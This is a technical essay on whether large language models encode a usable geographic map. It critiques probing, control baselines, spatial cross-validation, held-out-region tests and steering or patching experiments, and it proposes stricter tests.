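A probe is itself trained, so some of its accuracy may come from what it learned in training rather than from what the language model represents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this, called a control task. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and they found that some popular probes had low selectivity.

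Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't transfer directly to coordinates. The same words occur in their training and test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising them. Each place is in either the training set or the test set, and memorising a random position for Lyon doesn't help the probe predict one for Lille. The probe will therefore score around zero on random positions, however much of the real map it supplies itself rather than reading from the model.

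A suitable control would keep what the training and test places share, which is mostly their country. Researchers could move whole countries to random positions, so that all French places move to where Kenya is but keep their arrangement. A probe that reads country labels would do just as well on this scrambled world as on the real one. If the activations already place France near Spain, the real world should be easier to learn than the scrambled one.

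A linear probe on activations with thousands of dimensions could probably fit almost any arrangement of a few hundred countries, so the two scores might be close even for a model with an excellent map. Compressing the activations to their 20 or so main directions would make the test more sensitive, because the probe would have too few weights to give every country an arbitrary position, and its fit would depend more on the arrangement it was given.

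### An untrained network with a map

Another way to measure how much the probe itself contributes is to train it on a network that has learned nothing. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, did this in response to Gurnee and Tegmark, to argue that meaningful patterns inside a model are no evidence of general intelligence. They took the places in the world dataset from the top ten countries in the FIFA football ranking, passed data about each place through a small network with random weights, and trained a ridge probe on the result. They give no score for the probe's predictions for unseen places, but on a world map these were recognisable, though "certainly not perfect".

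What they fed to the network matters a great deal. The input included each place's own latitude and longitude, mixed with random noise:

$$0.5\times\text{coordinate}+0.5\times\varepsilon$$

If the 5 in their description of the noise $\varepsilon$ is its standard deviation in degrees, the network in effect received each coordinate with a typical error of 5 degrees, or about 550 km of latitude. That is more accurate than most of the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions. They also added many irrelevant random features, but the network only had to preserve the coordinates it had been given.

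Altmeyer and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that Llama-2's training text probably contained coordinates, or things that correlate with them. That is likely, but it is a claim about how the model came to encode location. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, the model received only a name at test time, and a random network doesn't have what it would need to turn "Lyon" into a position. The demonstration shows that a probe can find coordinates that survive a random transformation, which Kutluozen and colleagues showed more carefully with their crumpled square, but it doesn't show that an untrained language model would produce a map from names.

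A fair null model would run the real place names through Llama-2's architecture with random weights. Such a network still gives different tokens different vectors, so a probe could learn which word pieces are common in which parts of the world. Garg's letter counts and the token-embedding baseline suggest the probe would score roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Any improvement over the random network's score would have to come from training the language model.

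### Close neighbours in the training set

Most coordinate studies choose test places at random, so many of these places have near neighbours in the training set. Ecologists have argued for years about whether this matters. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) intensified the debate with *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, which used data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa. They grouped the trees into about 60,000 one-kilometre-wide squares and trained a model to predict the mass of living trees per hectare from satellite images, climate and terrain.

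The model had an $R^2$ of 0.53 on randomly chosen test squares. When the squares were divided into 44 regional clusters and the model was tested on each cluster after training on the others, $R^2$ fell to 0.14. The model was also tested on single squares after all training squares within a given distance were removed. $R^2$ was about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. Forest mass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km.

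A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the first model mainly used the satellite and climate data to locate each square, so that it could copy the values of nearby squares. They checked this by predicting a square's coordinates from the same data, and the typical error was only about 25 km. Rainfall, altitude and reflected light together identify a location very well, though none of them directly measures position.

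A coordinate probe could work the same way. If Otranto's activation resembles those of other towns in southern Italy, for whatever reason, the probe can place Otranto using the coordinates it learned for those towns. The usual check for spatial patterns in the errors would not reveal this. In the forest study, the errors under random testing had no spatial autocorrelation.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) object in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that holding out regions does not measure a map's accuracy, which is its average error over the whole area. A random sample of that area estimates this error without bias, whether or not nearby values are alike. If most of the area is close to a training point, most test points should be too.

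They showed this in part of the Amazon, treating an existing map of forest mass as the truth so they could calculate the real error. They drew 500 training sets of 500 squares under each of three sampling schemes. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread over the area, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both methods that kept training data away from the test squares overestimated the error under every scheme, and removing all training data within 350 km overestimated it most. Holding out a region also removes its climate and soils from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate to new conditions.

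Ecologists still have not agreed on how to evaluate a map when no random sample of the area exists, as a group that includes Jakub Nowosad and Hanna Meyer wrote in May 2026.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for coordinate probes, because nobody needs a probe to look up coordinates. The random split correctly estimates how well the probe will place other names from the same list. A region holdout tests whether the activations place a region correctly relative to the rest of the world when the probe was trained without coordinates from that region. Wadoux and colleagues' main objection concerns estimates of average accuracy, so it doesn't apply to region holdouts used this way, but their point about extrapolation does.

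### Countries the probe has never seen

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with all the places in one country held out. They repeated this for US states and for the boroughs of New York. They scored each probe by its proximity error, the share of other places that the probe puts closer to a place's true location than it puts the place itself. The table gives the averages for Llama-2-70B and includes the same test on the death years of historical figures.

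| What the probe never saw | Error with it in training | Error with it held out |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| A century | 0.115 | 0.119 |

The smaller models gave similar results. Random predictions would score 0.5, so the probes kept some information about countries and states, but little about boroughs.

But 0.5 is too easy a benchmark. If a model has one feature per country and nothing else, the probe learns no weight for the held-out country's feature and puts all its places at the average position of the training set, which is in the middle of the data and so seldom very far from the truth. If places covered a disc evenly and the probe placed all the others correctly, guessing the centre would give an average proximity error of 0.29. The scores of 0.164 and 0.188 are better than that, but by a smaller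 margin than they beat 0.5.

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed each held-out country. It generally got the direction right but not the location. They infer that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. They acknowledge that region features on several levels could also explain the result.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose the model has a feature for "is in western Europe" and one for each country. Imagine $m$ western European countries in the training set, all at about the same distance $d$ from the average position. Ridge regression prefers small weights, so it splits that distance between the region's weight $u$ and each country's own weight $v$. It needs $u+v=d$ and keeps $u^2+mv^2$ as small as possible, which gives

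$$u=\frac{m}{m+1}\,d$$

When a country is missing from training, the probe can place it using only what it learned about the region. With three neighbours in the training set, the probe places the country in the right direction from the average position, but only three quarters of the way to its true one. It does this even though the model has no layout within the region.

Error rose less when Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole type of entity, such as one class of building or natural feature. For the 70B model, it went from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places. The probe therefore finds location in much the same directions for different kinds of place. A model with country labels would also pass this test, since lakes and cities are in the same countries.

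### Continents the probe has never seen

Barenholtz held out whole continents, and every representation failed. The table gives the median errors in degrees, latitude first, then longitude. The $R^2$ row combines the predictions for all five continents.

| Continent held out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 25 / 33 | 18 / 26 | 20 / 17 |
| Americas | 19 / 142 | 19 / 142 | 27 / 153 |
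| Asia | 12 / 77 | 9 / 63 | 7 / 70 |
| Europe | 38 / 39 | 40 / 26 | 34 / 24 |
| Oceania | 61 / 168 | 45 / 181 | 54 / 148 |
| $R^2$, continents held out | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.22 / −0.64 |
| $R^2$, random test places | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

An $R^2$ below zero is about what a probe would score on a new continent if it had learned nothing that carries over, so it doesn't imply that the probe reversed the map. Such a probe predicts the average location of the training places, and removing a continent moves that average away from the continent. If a continent has a share $p$ of the places and its average lies a distance $d$ from the overall average, the prediction misses the continent's average by $d/(1-p)$. For the Americas, with 31% of the places, this error is 1.44 times the error from guessing the overall average.

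With rough central longitudes of 90° W for the Americas, 10° E for Europe, 20° E for Africa, 90° E for Asia and 145° E for Oceania, this guess gives a combined $R^2$ of about −0.7, compared with Llama's longitude score of −0.64. The guess would also miss the Americas by about 147 degrees and Oceania by about 149, close to Llama's errors of 153 and 148, so the probe transferred almost nothing about longitude.

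The result fairly measures how well the probe generalizes, but it is a harsh test of the model's own coordinates. Without the Americas, nearly all the training longitudes lie between Iceland and the eastern edge of the map at 180°. A linear probe has to extrapolate far beyond that range, and a slight bend in the model's coordinates would throw off its predictions. Barenholtz's results for historical figures show how much this can matter. When blocks of death years were held out, Llama's median error was 97 years for 1600 to 1814, which has training data on both sides, and 337 years for 1815 to 2021, a block of nearly the same length at the end of the scale.

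The break in the longitude scale at 180° adds to the problem. If the probe continued east from New Zealand across the Pacific and put a Californian town at 240° E, which is the same as 120° W, it would be exactly right, but the scoring would count an error of 360 degrees. Pythia's median error of 181 degrees for Oceania is impossible on a globe, where no two points differ by more than 180 degrees of longitude.

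The country and continent tests also differ in how close the remaining training places are. Without France, the training set still includes Spain, Belgium and Italy, but without the Americas it has nothing close to Peru. The two results are therefore compatible. Both could come from a model whose map is accurate locally but distorted over long distances, or from a model with layers of region labels. Researchers could test intermediate distances by removing all training places within 100 km of each test place, then 300, 1,000 and 3,000 km, as Ploton and colleagues did with forests. A sudden drop in probe accuracy once the buffer covers the test place's whole country would point to country labels.

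### Scoring the shape of a missing region

The two models predict different results for the held-out country, in this case France. If the activations contain only region labels, the probe cannot tell French towns apart along the directions it learned from other countries, and any scatter in their predicted positions should be unrelated to their real positions. If the activations contain a map, the probe should arrange the towns correctly relative to one another, even if it places all of France in Poland and at half its size.

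Ordinary $R^2$ cannot detect that a probe has arranged a country's places correctly if it has also shifted them all. Suppose the latitudes in a country have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the probe puts every place exactly 10 degrees too far north. Within that country, $R^2$ is $1-100/4$, or −24, although the arrangement is perfect. Barenholtz reports errors in degrees for each continent, and $R^2$ only for the continents combined, for the related reason that the variation within one continent is too small to judge the errors against.

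A better method would align the two maps before scoring them. Write $y_i$ for the true position of a place in the missing region and $\hat y_i$ for the predicted one, both as kilometres east and north on a flat local map. The score after alignment is

$$S=1-\min_{s,R,t}\frac{\sum_i\|y_i-(s\,R\,\hat y_i+t)\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}$$

where $s$ enlarges or shrinks the predicted map, $R$ rotates it and $t$ shifts it. Mirror images should not count, since a France with Brittany in the east is wrong. In the example above, $S$ is 1. A probe that puts all the places on one point gets 0.

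The probe's targets should also change, from latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\theta$ to a position on a sphere:

$$(\cos\phi\cos\theta,\ \cos\phi\sin\theta,\ \sin\phi)$$

If a probe predicts three-dimensional coordinates instead of latitude and longitude, California and New Zealand are no longer at opposite ends of the longitude scale, but across an ocean from each other. Researchers would move each predicted point to the nearest point on the sphere and measure its error along the surface. A probe trained without the Americas would still have to extrapolate, because its training data would include no places from that part of the sphere.

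Alignment makes the test easier to pass, so it needs a strict null model. The score can't fall below zero, and two unrelated smooth maps will often line up fairly well after a shift and a rotation. Researchers should compare $S$ with its values for surrogate maps of the same smoothness. They should also calculate it for a probe trained on letter counts and one trained on climate and language, either of which might put Alsace on the German side of France. Because $S$ ignores where the probe places the region, they should also report the distance from the region's true centre, alongside the same distance for a baseline that guesses the average training location.

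Static vectors also need to be tested on held-out regions. In Barenholtz's comparison, with continents held out, the entity vectors for Wikipedia articles scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude, while Llama scored −0.22 and −0.64. Llama had done much better than the vectors on random test places, but that advantage did not extend to continents the probe had never seen, at least for a model of this size and before any alignment.

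## Whether models use the map

Even a probe that placed an unseen continent correctly would only show what the activations contain. The model might never use that information when it writes. Suppose two of the numbers in every activation equal the place's latitude, but the later layers use only one of them. Ridge regression gives both numbers equal weight because they predict latitude equally well. Erasing the unused number would leave the model's answers unchanged, even though the probe relies on both equally.

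A model can also encode positions and still answer badly. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "A left of B, B above C" and asked about objects that no sentence had linked directly. Probes recovered relative positions about equally well from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with an English $R^2$ of 0.38 for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. Yet Qwen answered 49% of the English questions correctly and Llama only 4%. Random guessing would have scored above 4% on this multiple-choice test, so Llama probably often failed to answer in the required format.

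The probes did best in the middle layers and much worse near the end. An and colleagues took this as a sign that the models make little use of the positions when answering, though their interventions showed some effect. But the final layers mainly prepare the next word, so the positions could have influenced the answer in earlier layers.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

To test use, researchers change the activation and record what happens to the output. One method, ablation, removes whatever the activation encodes along a chosen direction. Write $a$ for the activation, $\bar a$ for the average activation and $d$ for a direction of length 1:

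$$a'=a-\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d\bigr)\,d$$

Every place now has the same value along $d$. If the model was using that value to tell north from south, its answers should get worse.

Steering adds a direction $d$ to an activation $a$, giving $a'=a+\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $d$ encodes latitude and the model uses it, shifting the activation for Lyon north along $d$ should make the model write about towns farther north.

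In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another. If they copy the activations for "Lille" into a prompt about Lyon and the model then names Lille's neighbours, those activations affect the answer. But they include everything the model encodes about Lille, so patching is better at finding where information is stored than at identifying what it is.

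Any large change can disrupt a model, so these experiments need a comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction for the language of a text, uses random directions scaled to the same length. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a random push barely moves the activation along the direction being tested. The tested direction can easily have a larger effect than random ones, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. A larger effect shows that the direction matters to the model's computation, but it doesn't show that the direction stands for latitude.

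The strength of the push also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* uses pushes of up to 30 times the average gap between two languages. Lyon and Lille are 5 degrees of latitude apart, so a push of 30 times that gap would move Lyon 150 degrees north, past the North Pole.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes changes to a model's activations at the words of the question from changes at the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. A change at the last token can make a particular answer more likely without involving any geography. Changing the activations at the place name is a better test of whether the model uses a map, because the model still has to compute the answer.

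### Neurons that respond to location

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as their coordinate probe. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that takes the activation as input through one set of weights and adds its output back through another, whereas in the Mistral study it was one of the numbers in an activation.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports neurons that track location for both cities and landmarks. The paper calls this very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features, because nobody trained these neurons to predict coordinates. But the neurons were chosen for their resemblance to a probe that had been trained on coordinates. If that probe relies partly on climate, the search will also find neurons that track climate.

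"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports ablations that suggest Llama-2-7B used the map. Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places in the text where its prediction of the next token worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate. In seven of them the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The correct token became six to eight times less likely.

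The model may use latitude to work out the climate, in which case the neuron is part of a working map. Or the neuron may respond to tropical climates, which lie near the equator. The text often contained the answer. One passage described a "dry tropical savanna climate" before the model had to produce the climate code "Aw", so the model did not need to know the location.

The ten worst passages for a second space neuron were all about Europe. In five of them, the correct next word was "Europe", including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. A feature that marks places as European would explain this, even if it didn't represent where those places are within Europe.

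Gurnee and Tegmark compared each ablated model only with the intact one. Ablating any neuron will affect some passages more than others, so their lists of the ten worst-affected passages would be more informative beside lists for randomly chosen neurons. They did compare a neuron that tracks release dates with nine others in the same layer. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They did not try to change the model's predictions about places this way.

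### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, used the probe itself to decide how to change the activations. They worked with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, and with cities in 100 countries. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most reduces the probe's error $L$ for a chosen location:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}$$

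The first experiment used a separate classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the activations at an earlier layer towards the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference. However, each step towards the true location adds part of the correct answer to the activation. Layers in these models add to the activation rather than replace it, so the change could reach the classifier even if no layer in between used it.

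In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed GPT-Neo's activation at the last token of the city's name in layer 12, over 80 steps, and checked which country the model named next. The logit in the table is the score from which the model calculates a word's probability.

| Direction of the change | Accuracy | Correct country in top five | Logit of the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.01 |
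| Away from it | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. The collapse in the other direction could be general damage. With a linear probe and squared error, each step away multiplies the error by the same factor. If the error grew by 5% a step, it would be about 50 times as large after 80 steps, and the activations would be far outside their normal range. Chen and colleagues report the random-noise comparison for the classifier but not for this experiment, and they leave the effect on tasks unrelated to geography for future work.

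In one test, Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's logits rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its prediction. They take this as evidence that the model has learned a spatial world model rather than simply memorised its training data.

A model with nothing but country labels would give the same result. As in the earlier example of such a model, the probe's weight for each country's label is the country's average latitude $\phi_c$ or longitude $\theta_c$. Buenos Aires is about 70 degrees south and 198 degrees west of Tokyo, so the first step changes the label for country $c$ in proportion to

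$$-70\,\phi_c-198\,\theta_c$$

with north and east counted as positive. The table takes 0° N, 0° E as the average location and scales the results so that Japan's is −1.

| Country label | Change |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.55 |
| Argentina | +0.50 |
| Brazil | +0.39 |
| China | −0.78 |
| South Korea | −0.93 |
| Japan | −1.00 |

The signs match for all five countries that Chen and colleagues name. The push strengthens the labels of western countries and weakens those of eastern ones. Because the probe learned the countries' positions from its training data, steering along the probe's weights adds that knowledge to a model that may not have had it. An experiment that only checks which country the model names can't detect this.

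### Steering an answer along a scale

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B for numbers instead of countries: the latitude, longitude, population and elevation of places, and the years people were born and died. They then used a regression to find the directions in the activations that best predict the model's own answers, right or wrong, which suits a test of use better than predicting true coordinates does. The $R^2$ was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Shuffled answers and random vectors gave no useful directions.

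Next they pushed the activations of 100 new people or places along each direction in 80 steps, staying within the range seen in real activations. They then computed the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the answer, comparing weaker and stronger pushes on the same item. They report that answers rise and fall with the push for several properties.

Their examples show how rough that relation can be. The model correctly gives 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth. The strongest push forwards along the leading direction changed this to 1941. Pushes backwards gave 1882, 1619, 1888 and then 1815. The rank correlation was still 0.91.

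Zittau, a town in Germany, had a correlation of 0.98. The model's estimate of the town's population was 40,000 before any change and 12,000 after the strongest push down. A push up of a fifth of the maximum raised the estimate to 1.3 billion, and a push of half the maximum raised it to 7.5 billion. Those are roughly the populations of India and the world, so the push may have made the model treat Zittau as a different kind of place rather than a larger town.

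Latitude could behave the same way. In a model with only country labels, a stronger push north gives more weight to countries farther north, so its answers could also rise in order. Heinzerling and Inui show that the directions affect what the model writes, but we can't tell from a high rank correlation whether the model is moving a place across a map or switching from one remembered value to another.

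In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report another steering experiment. They added directions for relations such as "above" and "left" to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to change the positions of objects described in the prompt, and they conclude that the model uses these directions. But they counted a trial as a success if the output contained words for the intended relation, so an intervention that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass. The prompts also state where every object is, so the experiment does not test geography learned in training.

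### Replacing a distance with "near"

De Sabbata and colleagues patched activations in Gemma 2 2B to find out how it processes distance. Their prompts covered 249 British places with more than 50,000 people. One version said that the place is "located near the city of" and left the model to continue. The other replaced "near" with one of 20 distances, from five to a thousand miles. They copied activations from the "near" prompt into the distance prompt, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and calculated

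$$D(\text{distance},\text{near})-D(\text{patched},\text{near})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. A positive result means that patching brought the output closer to that of the "near" prompt.

The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the last token of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". It was weaker and more spread out for "miles from". Long distances gave larger effects, except for "a hundred" and "a thousand" miles.

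This shows that the model uses the stated number, but the place name is the same in both prompts, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model knows where the place is. The measure also leaves out which cities the model named. Britain is too small for the longest distances, so the model could complete those prompts truthfully only with a foreign city, which may be one reason the effects were larger. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary. Calculating how far each named city is from the place in the prompt would bring the experiment closer to testing for a map.

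### Steering within one country

The confounds that make a probe hard to interpret are still there when researchers steer with it. Suppose the probe's weights are

$$w=b\,p+c\,t$$

where $p$ is a direction for position and $t$ is a separate one for temperature. A push along $w$ then changes temperature as well. If the model encodes only temperature, $b$ is zero, but the push can still change its answer to a question about latitude, because the model can infer that a colder place is probably farther north.

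Researchers could remove country as a confound by using only French towns. They would subtract the average activation for southern towns from the average for northern towns, leaving Lyon out of both. The country label would cancel out because all the towns share it. They would then add the difference to the activation for Lyon and ask the model which towns are near Lyon. The table compares this intervention with three others.

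| What is added to Lyon's activation | If the model uses position | If it uses country labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northern minus southern French towns | Mâcon, then Dijon, then Reims as the push grows | no consistent change |
| The world probe's direction for north | towns farther north, at first in France | towns in northern countries |
| Belgian average minus French average | Belgian towns | Belgian towns |
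| A random direction of the same length | no consistent change | no consistent change |

Only the first row separates the two explanations. Labels for French regions could still produce part of the effect, but the answers should then jump from one region to another as the push grows. If the model uses a map, the answers should move gradually, and a push to the north should not change their longitude.

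The experimenter should also ask the model about Lyon's country, language, population and climate. Some side effects are expected. Reims is about 2 °C cooler than Lyon, so a model that works out climate from position should also lower its temperature for Lyon by about 2 °C. If the temperature drops by 10 °C while the neighbours the model names stay the same, the push is mostly changing temperature rather than position. Places such as Quito, where latitude is a poor guide to climate, would make these two effects easier to tell apart.

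If researchers already have directions for temperature, language and wealth, they can put them in the columns of a table $V$ and remove them from the push:

$$w^*=w-V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top w$$

If $w^*$ still moves Lyon's neighbours north, those attributes can't be the reason, at least as far as the directions in $V$ capture them. However, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that concepts can rarely be separated this cleanly, and reports that across 100 concepts the same kind of push works on some inputs and not on others. The experiment should therefore cover hundreds of towns and report how much the results vary.

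### Questions that need geometry

Researchers can also test models without using their activations, by asking questions that can't be answered just by knowing which country each place is in. Radouane and colleagues wrote such questions about 506 electoral wards in English metropolitan districts, which are all in the same country. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right answer from three options 71.7% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. Knowing which district each ward belongs to, and where the 25 districts are relative to one another, might be enough to get that score.

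The same model did much worse on yes-or-no questions, with 55.0% accuracy. It answered both a question and its opposite correctly in 25.7% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen3-1.7B got both right in only 0.3% of cases, although its overall accuracy was 49.1%. It evidently almost always gave the same answer to "Is X west of Y?" and "Is X east of Y?", so one of the two was correct.

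Some of the errors come from the definition of "close". The test counted wards as close if they were within 47.8 km, but Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers fit a limit of about 17 km better. Scoring its answers to the distance questions against that limit raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, to 70.0%.

Radouane and colleagues then added the coordinates, distance, bearing and definition of "close" to the prompt. The models should have been able to read most answers directly from it, yet the best average gain was 1.9 points, and yes-or-no accuracy stayed near 50%. A model that fails when given the distance may fail without it for the same reason, so its low scores are weak evidence that it lacks a map.

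The probe results don't settle whether models use the map either. The probe for abstraction predicts which type of relation a question is about, such as direction or distance. It can do this from words like "west" and "close" in the question, without any information about where the wards are.

### Predicting what an unseen neighbourhood is like

Country labels are also no help within a single city, where Chu and colleagues tested whether models can describe places they have not read about. They extracted short descriptions such as "three blocks from the nearest beach" from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, about 220,000 for each city. They divided each city into a grid and held out a fifth of the cells, which were roughly half a kilometre wide in Los Angeles and more than a kilometre wide in London. They trained each model further on the remaining cells, then asked it to describe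 locations in the held-out ones.

The table shows how closely gpt-oss-20b's descriptions matched those of real hosts in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The continuous encoding represents position as a list of 144 numbers instead of written coordinates.

| What the model received | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the grid cell | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.533 | 0.552 |
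| Continuous encoding | 0.552 | 0.561 |
| No model: descriptions copied from the four nearest training locations | 0.521 | 0.531 |

The first row shows how well a model can score using a list of memberships. The model had never seen the numbers of the held-out cells in training, so it could produce little more than phrases that suit the city in general, but it still scored about 0.5. Knowing the location added at most 0.05 or 0.06 to that score.

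Both kinds of coordinates beat copying from neighbours, and the gap grew with distance from the training data. Copying got much worse beyond about 200 metres. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models learned spatial patterns that go beyond the nearest examples. But a copied description includes details specific to one address, while a model can produce phrases common throughout the area. A fairer baseline would collect the most common descriptions from a wider circle of training locations.

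They also tested whether the generated descriptions are useful as extra training data for a separate system that locates a description on the map. In London, adding descriptions from Gemma-4-12B raised the share of locations that fell within the system's best 1% of the area from 55.1% to 56.0%. Adding copied descriptions raised it to 55.5%.

These results show that a language model can learn a smooth relation between position and text when it receives the position as input. They are weaker evidence about the geography it learned from ordinary text. Before the extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B wrote descriptions of the training locations that were less accurate than a description drawn at random from the same city.

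### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, came closer to testing the geography a model already has. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distance and compass direction from known cities to five places with labels such as "City 50337". In one example, the place was 16,900 km from Sydney. The five places were really Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that nearby cities would not reveal its identity, and added noise to the distances so that they would not match published figures exactly.

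No single statement identifies the city. The distance to Sydney narrows its position to a circle, and fixing a point takes several such circles. Yet the trained models could name the hidden city and answer questions about its country and food, consistently doing better than a baseline that used the same answers with the hidden cities' names shuffled. Models given up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, without the extra training, essentially failed.

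A list of country memberships could not produce this result, because it contains no distances. The model must already encode some information about how far apart places are. That information could be a table of distances between famous cities, like the one in a road atlas, which would let the model match the pattern for City 50337 to the one for Paris.

A model might also identify the hidden cities using only the locations of countries and the most famous city in each. All five are the largest cities in their countries, so a model that could place City 50337 only in France would probably still answer Paris. Hiding Limoges or Nancy instead would show whether the model can locate a place within a country.

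The models also predicted distances from the hidden places to cities they had not been paired with in training. For cities at least 2,000 km away, the average error was 283 km. Knowing only the countries' positions could also produce an error of about this size. If a distant country is a square 1,000 km across, with cities spread evenly over it and one side parallel to the line from the hidden place, measuring to the country's centre instead of to each city gives an average error of about 250 km.

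Predictions for cities closer than 2,000 km were worse. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble writing distances shorter than any in their training data. That is plausible, but it means the experiment is not a good test at short distances, where a detailed map would matter most.

### Towns that exist only in the training data

If the places were invented, a model couldn't rely on what it has read about real ones such as Paris. Avery and colleagues' artificial texts already describe maps with known layouts, and a researcher could adapt them to train a language model. The adapted texts would give distances between some pairs of fictional towns and assign each town to a fictional country. Each country's towns would be scattered across the whole map, so that knowing a town's country wouldn't help locate it.

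The model would then have to estimate distances between towns that no text had mentioned together. If it has learned only which country each town is in, it can do no better than give the same answer for every pair of towns from the same two countries. A model with a map should get the individual distances roughly right.

The same model would allow a much stricter steering test, because a town's new position determines its exact distance to every other town. If two towns lie 300 km apart on an east–west line and steering moves one of them 400 km north, the model should put them 500 km apart.
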